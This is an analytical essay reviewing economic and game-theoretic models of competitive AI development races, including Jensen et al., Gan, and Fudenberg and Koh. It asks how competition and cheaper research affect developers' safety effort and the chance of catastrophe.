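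Their explanation starts with a firm's gain from innovating, which is its profit afterwards minus its profit now. Suppose two level firms each earn 20, while a firm that gets one step ahead earns 50 and leaves the other with nothing. Getting ahead is then worth 30 to a level firm, and catching up is worth 20 to a laggard. If fiercer competition cuts level firms' profits to zero, getting ahead is worth 50, so level firms try harder to innovate. Laggards try less, because catching up now brings them no immediate profit, only a chance to get ahead later.

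The balance between these effects shifts because competition also affects how many industries are level. Level firms have little reason to innovate where competition is weak, so they tend to stay level, and a little more competition spurs them to innovate. When competition is fierce, one firm soon pulls ahead and the other has little reason to catch up. Most industries then have a leader and a laggard, and more competition weakens the laggard's incentive further. As the model also predicted, the data showed wider technological gaps in more competitive industries, and a higher and steeper curve in industries where firms were technologically close.

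The inverted U can be a reason to doubt that competition always speeds up research, but it is a weaker reason for frontier labs, because the slowdown comes from firms that have fallen behind. For close rivals, the model predicts that stronger competition always increases research. More competition could therefore reduce research across an industry while still increasing it among the two or three leading firms. Patents also measure how much firms invent, which is weak evidence of how soon they release their inventions or how long they test them.

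### Speed as the only choice

Firms in these models don't choose how safe the product is. The prize is worth 100 whether the winner took four months or three years, and going slower saves a firm money without making the product safer. The models don't include accidents, so the waste from racing is duplicated or overpriced research.

That makes it risky to read the cost-halving example as a result about caution. It shows that two close rivals can be left with little of the saving, which could make a safety margin harder to afford. But if a firm with a dangerous product forfeited the prize, the same rivals might spend part of the saving on testing to win.

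A race model can include danger without letting developers trade safety for speed. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026), advancing the technology raises the risk of a disaster that would wipe out every firm's profits, but a firm can respond only by stopping development. In Gan's model, labs choose how much compute to devote to capability research, but their safety effort is fixed. Other models let developers choose how much safety to give up for speed, so an efficiency gain can change both.

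## When does cheaper research make racing developers less safe?

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which teams can get ahead by skimping on safety. The model doesn't include the cost of research, but later models that do build on it.

### Giving up safety to win

Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety) after learning its capability. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The risk of disaster then depends only on the winner's safety level. If that level is 0.6, the winner's AI has a 60% chance of working safely and a 40% chance of causing a disaster.

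A team's payoff is 1 if it builds a safe AI, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team builds a safe AI. Armstrong and colleagues call *e* enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind which team builds the safe AI, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's safe AI as bad as a disaster.

When every team knows the others' capabilities, the leader's safety level depends on how far ahead it is. Suppose the leader is 0.3 ahead of the second team, enmity is 0.5, and the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6. To overtake, the second team would have to cut its own safety level to just under 0.3, so winning would be worth slightly less than 0.3 to it. Letting the leader win is worth 0.3, because the leader succeeds 60% of the time and the second team values that success at 0.5. The second team therefore has no reason to overtake, but it would have one if the leader were any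 more careful. In general, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

The formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster when µ is 2, so that teams can differ in capability by up to twice as much as they can differ in safety:

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
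| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More enmity always increases the danger or leaves it at zero. Adding teams usually increases it too, partly because the top two are then likely to be closer in capability. But adding teams can reduce the danger when each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams take risks then, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one. With µ at 4 and enmity at 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from 4.7% with two teams to 4.0% with five.

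In this model, an efficiency gain could raise or lower the risk. If it added the same amount to every team's capability, the risk wouldn't change, because only the differences between teams matter. If it doubled every team's capability, those differences would double too. With two teams, enmity at 1 and public capabilities, the risk would then fall from 42% to 23%. But if the gain helped weaker teams catch up and halved µ to 1, the risk would rise to 67%. Tools that every lab can buy seem more likely than a lab's private tools to narrow the gaps.

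The fall to 23% also depends on the assumption that a team gains no more from skimping on safety than it did before. That is doubtful when testing is the bottleneck, as it is in the hypothetical release cycle after the efficiency gain.

### When luck matters

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, allow for luck in a race between two states. A parameter *m*, which they call decisiveness, sets how much a lead is worth:

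chance of winning = 1 / (1 + exp(−*m* × lead))

The lead is the difference between the two scores. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning when decisiveness, *m*, is 1, a 65% chance when *m* is 6 and a 99% chance when *m* is 50. When *m* is low, giving up safety improves a state's chance of winning only slightly, so states stay careful. Higher decisiveness usually makes the race more dangerous.

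States compete less if they learn that they are far apart, but each cuts safety sharply to get ahead if they learn that they are close. The second effect is stronger only when small leads are decisive. In the paper's worked example, public information is safer than private information when *m* is below about 6 and more dangerous when it is above. Keeping both states ignorant even of their own capabilities is always at least as safe as letting each know its own.

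Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be high when a new technology iterates on an existing one. This probably describes successive AI models better than a search for an entirely new method. Cheaper experiments might also raise decisiveness if they let labs test more ideas before committing to one and so rely less on luck.

The historical evidence for these effects is suggestive at best. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for an atomic bomb ranged from 1 pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists still published important results on fission. As the uncertainty fell, the United States increased secrecy and spending. But publishing results isn't the same as taking precautions, and the war also gave governments reasons for secrecy. Emery-Xu and colleagues also attribute the rapid American missile build-up to a mistaken belief that the Soviet Union was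 far ahead. But by 1961 the United States knew that it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's 4, so the mistake can't explain the missiles it built after that, which brought the total to more than 1,000 by 1965.

Luck also makes the follower's safety important, because the follower might win. In the model, when a small lead is almost decisive and both states know their positions, the follower's safety level is only 1 − *e* times the leader's, or a tenth of it when enmity (*e*) is 0.9. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that, in a laboratory race, participants' choices between safe and unsafe development depended on the state of the race and their opponent's earlier choices. Unsafe choices can therefore prompt more unsafe choices, even if neither player intended to be reckless.

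### Cheaper compute for every developer

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, ask directly whether cheaper research makes a race less safe. Developers in their model buy compute at a price *r* per unit and divide it between performance, which helps them win, and safety. If *X*ₚ is the compute for performance and *X*ₛ is the compute for safety, then

performance: *p* = *B* × *X*ₚ^*β*

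safety: *s* = *A* × *X*ₛ^*α* × *p*^(−*θ*)

Here *s* is the odds that a developer doesn't cause a disaster, so *s* = 9 means a 90% chance of avoiding one. *B* measures how productive the developer is at performance research, and *A* measures the same for safety research. *β* and *α* measure how well performance and safety research, respectively, respond to more compute. If either is 0.5, quadrupling the compute for that research doubles the result. *θ* measures how much harder safety becomes as performance improves. If *θ* is 1, doubling performance halves *s* unless the developer uses more compute for safety. If *θ* is negative, better performance makes a system safer, which might happen if customers buy only safe products.

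A developer's chance of winning is its share of total performance. The winner gets 1 if nobody causes a disaster, but if anyone does, every developer loses *d*. Either way, they all pay for their compute.

Substituting the first equation into the second gives

*s* = (*A* / *B*^*θ*) × *X*ₛ^*α* × *X*ₚ^(−*θβ*)

If a developer multiplies both kinds of compute by *c*, its safety odds change by a factor of *c*^(*α* − *θβ*), so they fall if *θ* > *α*/*β*. Jensen and colleagues found that, for identical developers, cheaper compute makes a disaster more likely exactly when this condition holds.

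When *α* and *β* are both 0.5, the threshold for *θ* is 1. Suppose a developer starts with a 90% chance of avoiding a disaster, and all compute doubles. If *θ* is 1.5, the doubling multiplies the safety odds by 2^(−0.25), or about 0.84, which lowers that chance to about 88%. If *θ* is 0.5, it multiplies the odds by 2^0.25, or about 1.19, which raises the chance to about 91%.

The condition can also be expressed in terms of how much safety work a developer needs. A developer that doubles its compute for performance must multiply its compute for safety by 2^(*θβ*/*α*) to keep its safety odds constant. If *α* and *β* are equal, this factor is about 2.8 when *θ* is 1.5 and 1.4 when *θ* is 0.5. Above the threshold, the developer must devote a growing share of its compute to safety to keep those odds constant.

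Doubling both kinds of compute gives the right answer even though developers don't have to increase them equally. At given safety odds, identical developers would spend the same amount of money on each kind as before, and at half the price that money buys twice as much of both. If doubling both would lower the safety odds, developers shift some spending towards safety, but not enough to cancel the whole fall. Jensen and colleagues found that their result held when they solved the model numerically for many combinations of parameters, but they didn't prove it for every case.

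An invented example shows the size of the response. Two developers each start with a 5% chance of causing a disaster, *d* is 1, *α* and *β* are 0.5, and the price of compute halves. (*A* differs between the two rows so that both start at 5%.)

| | Safety share before | Safety share after | Each developer's chance of causing a disaster after |
|---|---|---|---|
| *θ* = 1.5 | 35% | 39% | 5.4% |
| *θ* = 0.5 | 26% | 24% | 4.5% |

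When *θ* is 1.5, an efficiency gain leads developers to devote a larger share of their compute to safety but still makes them more dangerous. Both effects reverse when *θ* is 0.5. A lab's safety share, even if measured perfectly, could therefore be a misleading sign of whether an efficiency gain has made the lab more careful.

The example also assumes that compute becomes cheaper for both kinds of research. AI tools might instead help capability research more, for instance because it is easier to check whether code runs faster than whether a model is safe. In the equations, that is an increase in *B*. Since *B*^*θ* is in the denominator, a higher *B* for every developer lowers safety whenever *θ* is positive, even below the threshold. In the example with *θ* at 0.5, doubling *B* at the original price would raise each developer's chance of causing a disaster from 5% to about 6.2%. (Cheaper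 safety methods raise *A*, and developers may trade some of that gain for speed.)

So the threshold of *α*/*β* applies only to gains that help safety and capability research equally. If most of the benefit goes to capabilities, cheaper research is more dangerous than the threshold suggests.

### Cheaper compute for one developer

If only one developer gets cheaper compute, a small saving can make a disaster more likely, while a very large one can make it less likely. Jensen and colleagues held one developer's compute price constant and lowered the other's. Unless *θ* was low, the chance of avoiding a disaster first fell. As the price approached zero, that chance rose towards 100%. A developer with an overwhelming advantage can be almost certain to win and still have plenty of compute left for safety. If its advantage is small, it still has to compete, and its rival may neglect safety to keep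 up.

This result depends on the prize having a fixed size. Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that it wouldn't strictly hold if developers also valued better performance for its own sake. Frontier labs earn more from more capable models, so a lab that no rival could catch might still put much of its advantage into capabilities. A lab also needs a very large advantage to reach the safe end of the curve, so one whose internal tools are only somewhat better than its rivals' could be in the dangerous part.

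If one developer is already better at performance research, a moderate saving usually does less harm when it goes to the leader than when it goes to the follower. Jensen and colleagues tested this by halving the price of research for one developer. When *θ* was moderately high, helping the leader was best, because a wider gap let it spend more on safety. When *θ* was higher still, helping nobody was best. When *θ* was low and any developer could cause a disaster, helping the follower was better, because it would otherwise cut corners on safety.

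Helping the more cautious developer can backfire too. In many of the cases Jensen and colleagues tried, giving cheaper compute to the developer that feared a disaster more was worse than giving it to its less cautious rival. The rival responded by skimping on safety, and the cautious developer couldn't make up for it. When the rival got the cheaper compute, it had less need to skimp, and the cautious developer gave up little safety to compete. However, the result depends on what caution means. If only the winner can cause a disaster and one developer believes safety is almost effortless, it is better to help the developer that doesn't believe this.

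Jensen's plain-language summary, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, concludes that changing prices alone doesn't look especially promising and suggests that discounts for developers that pass a safety audit would probably work much better. A lab gets efficiency gains from its own AI whether or not it passes an audit.

### Why firms may race for something they expect to lose from

In Jensen's model, the effect of cheaper research depends on how hard it is to make capable AI safe. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that the effect depends on the number of firms. In its model, firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of tasks. Each firm has limited resources, so putting more into speed improves its chance of being first but leaves less for safety.

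If the industry's total resources stay the same but more firms share them, more of the total goes to speed and the risk of disaster rises. When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, the firms race even though each expects AGI to leave it worse off.

Racing can still be rational because only one firm wins the prize, while a disaster hurts them all. Suppose a safe AGI is worth 100 to the winner, every firm loses 100 in a disaster, and the chance of disaster is 30%. With two firms, each has a 35% chance of winning safely, worth 35, and an expected loss of 30 from a disaster, so it expects to gain 5. With six firms, the chance of winning safely is worth only about 12 to each, but the expected loss from a disaster is still 30, so each expects to lose about 18.

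All six firms would be better off if nobody built AGI. But if one firm drops out and the others continue with the same risk, it gives up its chance of the prize and still expects to lose 30. Dziuda writes in a Harris School of Public Policy article (2026) that a disaster would affect the firms whether or not they were in the market, so "they may as well participate". This could explain why the heads of some AI companies warn of catastrophe while investing heavily in development.

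The argument's weak point is its assumption that dropping out changes little. If one firm's exit slowed the others enough to reduce the chance of disaster from 30% to below about 18%, that firm would do better to leave. But a firm will stay if it believes that its rivals would carry on regardless, or that it is more careful than they are.

A firm might also leave the race if it had to pay for any disaster it caused. Tan (2025), in *The Suicide Region*, argues that only making developers liable for ruin can stop such a race, and derives how much liability this would take. In the example with a 30% risk, winning is worth 70 (the expected value of the prize) more than letting a rival win. A penalty of more than about 233 for causing the disaster would outweigh this advantage. But the threat of a later court penalty can't deter a firm from risking a disaster that no court would survive. For the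 most extreme risks, the firm would have to pay in advance, for instance through compulsory insurance.

### When more resources help

In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, more resources per firm always bring AGI sooner. When the number of firms is below the critical number, more resources can also make AGI safer once someone builds it, but above that number they make it more dangerous.

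An invented model, not taken from their paper, shows how this can happen. It keeps the payoffs of 100 for a safe win and −100 for a disaster, and uses a discount rate of 10% a year. Each firm has resources *R* and devotes a fraction *z* of them to speed. Its hazard rate for reaching AGI is then *Rz* a year, and its AGI has a probability *z* of causing a disaster. Raising *R* from 0.1 to 1 gives every firm ten times the resources.

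| Number of firms | Chance of disaster, *R* = 0.1 | Chance of disaster, *R* = 1 | Average wait, *R* = 0.1 | Average wait, *R* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23.9% | 21.4% | 21 years | 2.3 years |
| 3 | 25.0% | 25.0% | 13 years | 1.3 years |
| 6 | 27.4% | 29.1% | 6.1 years | 7 months |

As in a patent race, a firm's gain from finishing is what it wins minus the value of its current position. More resources bring the outcome closer, so firms discount it less. If a firm expects to gain from the race, this makes its current position more valuable and gives it less reason to hurry. If it expects to lose from the race, its current position becomes less valuable and it has more reason to hurry. With three firms, the expected gain is exactly zero, so extra resources don't change the firm's choice.

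Risk changes much less than speed here. Having ten times the resources raises or lowers the chance of disaster by about two percentage points but cuts the wait for AGI by roughly nine-tenths. Even where an efficiency gain makes AGI slightly safer, it leaves much less time for anything outside the firms, such as regulation, to catch up.

Not every model finds that more firms mean more danger. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models players who each choose how far to push an unsafe activity without knowing the point at which it would destroy them all. The danger arises once there are two players, but adding more makes everyone less reckless. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that firms may release AI too early to gain a first-mover advantage, or too late because they wait to learn from a rival's experience. Having more firms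 seems most likely to increase risk when being first is very valuable and a firm can learn little by waiting for others to go first.

### Which case applies to AI?

The two sign changes rest on different assumptions, and one doesn't imply the other. In Jensen's model, developers can buy as much compute as they want, and cheaper compute produces more capable AI, which may be harder to make safe. Finishing early has no benefit beyond a better chance of winning. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, firms have limited resources and race towards the same goal, so extra resources change when they reach it and how safely. An industry could have few enough firms that extra resources help in the second model, but a high enough *θ* that cheaper compute does harm in the first. The overall effect would then depend on which assumptions describe AI development better.

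To estimate *θ*, researchers would need to run safety tests on models that differ in capability but have received the same amount of safety work. If doubling performance cut the odds of passing to a third of their previous value, *θ* would be about 1.6. They could estimate *α* by giving one model different amounts of safety work, and *β* from existing research on how performance grows with compute. Jensen and colleagues cite evidence that safety improves with compute on some benchmarks, but they note that there is far less research on this than on performance.

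Such estimates could easily be wrong about the risks that matter most. A test might measure how often a model refuses harmful requests, but *s* is the chance of avoiding a disaster, which nobody can measure through repeated trials. *θ* may also change with capability. It could be low while people can check a model's work and rise sharply once they can't, so later models might cross a threshold even if measurements on today's models put *θ* on the safe side.

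The number to compare with the critical number is how many firms have a realistic chance of being first, which is much smaller than the number of AI companies. We would also need to know how likely those firms think a disaster is, how much of the harm they expect to suffer, what coming second is worth, and how their rivals would respond if they left the race. A valuable second prize would make racing less of a gamble and raise the critical number.

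Firms' stated preferences are some evidence of whether the industry is above the critical number. If it is, firms would rather that nobody built AGI. Firms in an industry below that number might want a slower race but would still want someone to build it. Anthropic's statement that it expects it would slow down if others verifiably did the same is consistent with both. If a lab made real sacrifices to support a verifiable ban on AGI, that would be much stronger evidence that the industry is above the critical number. But if a lab didn't support a ban, that would prove little, since it might think the ban couldn't be enforced.

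## How much of the speed is due to competition?

The race models show which way competition pushes developers, but they give little indication of how much of a lab's speed is due to it. Estimating that requires comparing the lab's pace with the pace it would choose if being slower than its rivals had no downside. Gan makes this comparison for three identical frontier labs.

Competition can also speed up a firm in two different ways. A firm is tempted if it would go faster even when its rivals held back, because it would get ahead. It is forced if it would hold back when its rivals did, and goes faster only because they don't. A forced firm would slow down if it were assured that its rivals would too, but a tempted firm would take advantage of their restraint.

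### Three labs and a prize

Each lab in Gan's model chooses a share of its compute for capability research and keeps that share fixed from automated machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists. Another 5% goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers. Each lab's compute doubles every six months, and better models make research faster. A lab that uses 50% of its compute for capability research finishes in 18 months and makes the second half of its progress in the last three.

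Halving the share from 50% to 25% delays the finish by about four months. The delay isn't longer because quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace, and because a slower lab has more compute by the time it reaches each stage.

Going slowly gives safety knowledge more time to build up, and a year of safety research cuts the hazard at every later stage to about 36% of what it would have been. But a slower lab also spends more months with dangerous models in use. At a research share of 50%, one more month removes 10.8 percentage points of cumulative hazard (the hazard rate added up over the whole period) by adding knowledge, and adds 2.6 points by lengthening exposure. Gan calls the difference, about 8.3 points before rounding, the value of a month. If all three labs took the extra month, their chance of avoiding a disaster would rise from 25% to about 27%.

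A disaster at any lab wipes out all three labs. If there is no disaster, each lab has a business worth *B*, and one of them also wins a prize for commercial leadership worth 3*B*. Finishing earlier improves a lab's odds of winning the prize. If a lab finishes a year before its two rivals, and they finish at the same time, it wins 55% of the time, compared with 33% if all three finish together.

### The price of one more month

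Suppose one lab finishes a month later while the other two keep their pace. The delay reduces the present value of its expected earnings by 0.25% at the model's discount rate, *r*. It also reduces the lab's chance of winning the prize by about 1.7 percentage points. The prize is worth 3*B* and the lab expects to earn 2*B*, so the lower chance reduces its expected earnings by 2.5%. This second loss, as a fraction of expected earnings, is κ(*N* − 1)π/*N*, where *N* is the number of labs, π is the prize's share of the industry's total value (here 0.5) and κ measures how much a head start improves a lab's odds (here 0.075 a month).

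The benefit is a lower chance of disaster. But each lab produces only a third of the industry's hazard, so when one lab waits, the hazard falls by only a third of the value of a month, *V*. The lab accepts the delay if

*V*/*N* ≥ *r* + κ(*N* − 1)π/*N*

Multiplying by *N* gives the hurdle that the value of a month has to clear:

*V* ≥ *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π

With three labs, the hurdle is 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3% a month. If a common rule slowed every lab together, the hurdle would be only 0.25%, because every lab would get the full reduction in hazard and none would lose ground to another.

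Gan splits the 8.3% into 0.25 for discounting, 0.5 for the hazard externality and 7.5 for the contest over the prize. (The externality here covers only harm to the other labs. The model leaves out everyone else, so even its common rule isn't necessarily slow enough for society.)

The split makes the contest's effect look more independent of the hazard externality than it is. The lab loses 2.5% from worse odds, but this adds 7.5 percentage points to the hurdle because the lab counts only a third of the benefit of waiting, so the benefit has to be three times as large to cover any given loss. If each lab counted all the harm from its own research, the hurdle would be 0.25% + 2.5%, or 2.75%. The hazard externality therefore adds 0.5 points to the hurdle when there is no contest and 5.5 points when there is one.

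### Removing one cause at a time

The same problem arises when Gan asks how much of the danger each cause explains.

| | Hurdle per month | Research share | Time to finish | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Contest, but no hazard externality | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Hazard externality, but no contest | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
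| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

(The 37 months comes from putting the 3.1% share into the model's formula for arrival dates.)

A common rule lowers the chance of disaster by 69 percentage points. If the contest is removed first, its removal accounts for 63 of those points, or 91%. Removing the hazard externality first already lowers the chance of disaster to 33%, so removing the contest then accounts for only 39% of the total reduction. Neither order is more correct, because each cause makes the other worse. Averaged over the two orders, the contest's share is 65%.

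The order of counting makes less difference to speed itself. In this scenario, racing labs finish 51 months sooner than labs under the common rule. Competition explains most of that gap, accounting for about 72% if it is counted first and about 63% if it is counted second.

But the slow end of the comparison, a research share of 0.06%, is close to a complete pause on capability research. If the common rule could delay the finish by no more than a year, its best result would be a 30-month period with a 47% chance of disaster.

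### How much rests on the assumptions

The 75% chance of disaster and the labs' 50% research share are both inputs. Gan takes the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumes that racing labs choose the 50% share, then sets κ so that this share is a racing equilibrium. The 7.5 points attributed to the contest are what remains of the 8.3 after subtracting discounting and the hazard externality.

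The share attributed to competition therefore includes the effect of anything else that makes labs hurry, such as revenue from customers along the way or a belief that faster progress is good for the world. The calculation shows how strong competition would have to be if nothing else explained the speed, but it isn't evidence that competition is the only cause.

Labs' beliefs about the danger may matter even more. If the chance of disaster at full speed is 25%, the value of a month falls to 1.7%, and the contest has to account for only about 1 percentage point of the hurdle. Its share of the difference in risk drops to 69% or 20%, depending on the order. If the chance of disaster is below about 12%, discounting and the hazard externality would push labs in the model beyond a 50% research share even without a contest.

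Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates of the probability of catastrophe are between 5% and 10%, though these estimates don't assume development at full speed. In this model, lab leaders who estimated the same risk from their own work would race even with no prize for being first. Competition is a much better explanation for the speed of a lab whose leaders think the technology is very dangerous.

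The strength of competition also makes a large difference, and labs would slow down considerably even if it only weakened. If a head start mattered half as much, labs would choose a research share of 8% and take 29 months. If it mattered twice as much, they would put everything except their safety share into research and finish in under 15 months.

Adding labs also strengthens the race if each lab contributes less hazard as the number of labs grows. In that case, two labs would choose a research share of 11%, while four would choose the maximum of 95%. If each new lab instead added as much hazard as each existing one, research shares could fall as labs joined, although total risk still rose in every case Gan calculated.

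One robustness check comes close to testing the effect of an efficiency gain. Gan kept κ the same but changed how long labs would need at a research share of 50%. If they would need 12 months instead of 18, they raise their share to 95% and finish in 9.4 months. If they would need 24 months, they cut their share to 37% and take 26 months. In the faster case, labs speed up further instead of using any of the time saved for caution.

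That result depends on keeping the chance of disaster fixed at 75% for a 50% research share. A shorter period then has more danger per month, so hurrying through it avoids more exposure. An efficiency gain that didn't raise the monthly danger might not have this effect.

Because safety effort is fixed, the model can't show whether competition makes labs do less safety work. If a lab could choose its safety effort, it would move compute from customers to safety, because serving customers earns it nothing in the model.

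"Tempt" is the better word for these labs. At the common rule's pace, the value of a month is only 0.25%, so any lab would gain by speeding up while the others kept to the rule. Gan also considers an ideal form of open source, in which every lab publishes its findings immediately. No lab can then get ahead, and all of them slow to the common rule's pace without being told to. (Real releases come late and leave things out, and rivals abroad can use them too.)

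A lab in Gan's model can still choose to slow down while the others race. Gan's figures imply that a lab that cut its research share to 0.06% would lose about a fifth of its expected value, because it would keep its ordinary business. The model leaves out investors, and a real lab could lose far more if they abandoned it.

### When both firms would rather stop

Fudenberg and Koh describe a situation in which "force" fits better. Two firms advance at the same speed until they stop, and a firm that stops can't start again. It keeps earning money from the technology it has, but earns less if its rival continues. As long as either firm is still developing, a disaster can happen that would end both firms' profits.

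A firm gains from continuing a little longer if its profits rise by a larger percentage than the disaster risk it adds. If each firm can see at once whether the other has stopped, this condition sets a lower and an upper limit on how far the technology goes. It goes at least as far as a firm would take it if its rival had stayed at the starting point, and no further than the point where a firm would stop even if it optimistically assumed that its rival would stay at its current level.

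The upper limit can still be very dangerous. In one of the paper's examples, firms stop at a technology level of about 1.0 if they always split the market equally, but can go as far as about 3.5 if market share depends on who is ahead. The example's hazard rate implies a 22% chance of disaster before firms reach 1.0 and a 78% chance before they reach 3.5.

Beyond the upper limit, each firm would want to stop if it knew its rival had stopped, but stopping alone would mean losing ground without ending the danger. This is a coordination problem rather than a prisoner's dilemma, because neither firm would gain by breaking an agreement to stop. They only need to be confident that they will stop together. When stopping is immediately visible, either firm can safely go first because it knows the other will follow.

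Suppose instead that a firm learns only after a random delay that its rival has stopped. Until then, the firm that stopped falls behind and remains exposed to the danger. If the delay is long enough, there is an equilibrium in which both firms race until disaster, although stopping together is still possible. With faster detection, both firms eventually stop in every equilibrium, but they overshoot the limit because each would prefer the other to stop first.

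The required delay can be very long. In Fudenberg and Koh's numerical example, a disaster takes one unit of time on average to arrive if the race continues. Endless racing can sustain itself only if the average delay is longer than 15 units. The firms have so much to gain from stopping that even a small chance of the news arriving in time makes it worthwhile to stop first.

Distrust does more damage. Suppose each firm thinks its rival might never stop, whatever happens. With the same numbers and an average delay of two units, every equilibrium ends in disaster if a firm sees less than about a 9% chance that its rival is willing to stop. Between 9% and 17%, both stopping and endless racing are possible. At 50%, the chance that two firms willing to stop race forever is at most about 4%.

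These thresholds are low, but they depend on the danger being obvious. If the disaster rate were 0.6 instead of 1, the same formulas would raise the 9% threshold to 38%. Firms need to trust each other more when the technology is less dangerous, because they lose less by continuing.

When trust is low, detecting sooner whether a rival has stopped can make firms less likely to stop. Faster detection encourages a firm to stop first, since its rival will find out sooner. But it also means a firm loses less by carrying on until it has checked that its rival has stopped. If detection is poor, improving it can therefore keep two firms from stopping together when they otherwise would have, without making it good enough for either to stop alone.

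Fudenberg and Koh use the term "crazy type" for a firm that never stops, but a firm that thought the danger was small would behave the same way. Given how much experts disagree about AI risk, such a belief seems a more likely reason for labs to distrust each other than irrationality.

It is unclear whether frontier labs are in this position. Fudenberg and Koh quote remarks from the World Economic Forum in January 2026, where Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor joined it. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer that too, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Firms beyond the upper limit wouldn't need enforcement, only prompt, believable news that the others had stopped. Amodei's answer suggests he expects some developers to be tempted to cheat. A rival's stopping is also less reassuring in practice than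 in the model, since a lab that pauses can usually start again.

### Waiting for a rival to go first

Competition can also slow firms down. In a model by Choi and colleagues, two firms decide whether to release an AI product now or test it first. If a released product turns out to be unsafe, it harms people and costs the firm money, and the firm withdraws it. A firm that releases a safe product first keeps more than half of the market when its rival arrives.

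In an invented example that uses their equations, a safe product earns 100 per period for the whole market and an unsafe one costs 100. Both firms use the same underlying technology, so their products are either both safe or both unsafe. The chance that they are unsafe is 55%, and testing always reveals the fault. Releasing now therefore loses 10 on average in the first period. The table shows how much each firm can expect to gain or lose over both periods.

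| Share the first mover keeps | Both wait | Both release now | Release now alone | Wait while the rival releases now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 22.5 | 17.5 | 30.5 | 4.5 |
| 65% | 22.5 | 17.5 | 19.3 | 15.8 |
| 60% | 22.5 | 17.5 | 17.0 | 18.0 |

Both firms are better off if both wait than if both release now. But if the first mover keeps 90% of the market, each firm is tempted to release now even if its rival waits, and would suffer badly if it waited and its rival didn't. At 65%, a firm releases now only if it expects its rival to, which Choi and colleagues call "fear of missing out". Competition can then force a firm to release now but doesn't tempt it to, since either firm would wait if it could count on the other to do the same. At 60%, each firm waits whatever the other does, so competition neither tempts nor forces it to release now.

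The opposite problem appears when tests miss some faults. A firm can then learn something about its own product from a rival's release, just by waiting. Suppose the chance of both products being unsafe is 62%, tests catch 75% of unsafe products and the first mover keeps 60% of the market. Each firm expects a payoff of 7.0 if both release now and 5.4 if both wait. But a firm that waits while its rival releases expects 15.2, and one that releases alone loses 1.2. Neither goes first, even though both would earn more by releasing together than by both waiting.

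"Too late" means too late for the firms' combined profits. If an unsafe product could greatly harm other people, society may be better off when both firms wait. Choi and colleagues also find that competition doesn't affect early release once the product is likely enough to be unsafe, because firms would wait even if they could coordinate.

The model concerns when firms release products, not how fast they develop them. A lab could hold back a release and still train its next system at full speed. Waiting to learn from a rival's accident also makes sense only if the accident leaves the firm able to use the lesson. Waiting may explain caution about faulty products, but it offers little protection against a disaster that ruins every lab, as in Gan's model.

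### An experiment with people

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, by Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han, tested how people behave in such a race. They paired participants online and asked each to act as a company developing a technology. In each round, participants chose either safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, or unsafe development, which moved them forward 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The participant who was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2.

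Only the winner, or both participants if they tied, risked losing all their earnings from the race because of unsafe choices. The maximum risk, for someone who had always chosen unsafe development, was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Choosing it half the time halved the risk.

The main analysis covers 338 participants. Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions in advance, and the data supported neither. People didn't choose unsafe development less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%; both groups chose it 56% of the time. Their willingness to take risks in a separate gambling task didn't predict their choices either. Participants in the 10% group made unsafe choices 64% of the time, a small but statistically significant difference. However, the researchers added that group after seeing how people behaved in the first two.

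The scoring may explain why such different risks had so little effect. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds and the maximum risk is 90%. Two participants who always choose safe development tie and earn 59 points each. If one of them makes a single unsafe choice, that participant wins by half a step and earns about 99 points on average, even with a 10% risk of losing everything. So even in the group with the highest risk, one unsafe choice against a safe rival greatly raised a participant's expected score.

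The clearest of the other patterns in the data was that people responded to their rival. In a model that accounted for the state of the race, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had made one in the previous round. This looks more like "force", because people became less careful when their rivals did. But people who started with an unsafe choice, before they had seen their rival do anything, were also somewhat more likely to make unsafe choices later. The prize may have tempted them, or they may have expected their rival to start the same way.

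The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had chosen safe development, each step behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third, but this effect was only just statistically significant in one of the two full models and not significant in the other. By contrast, the estimates suggest that people who had just made an unsafe choice were more likely to make another the further ahead they were. Averaged over all situations, being behind had no clear effect.

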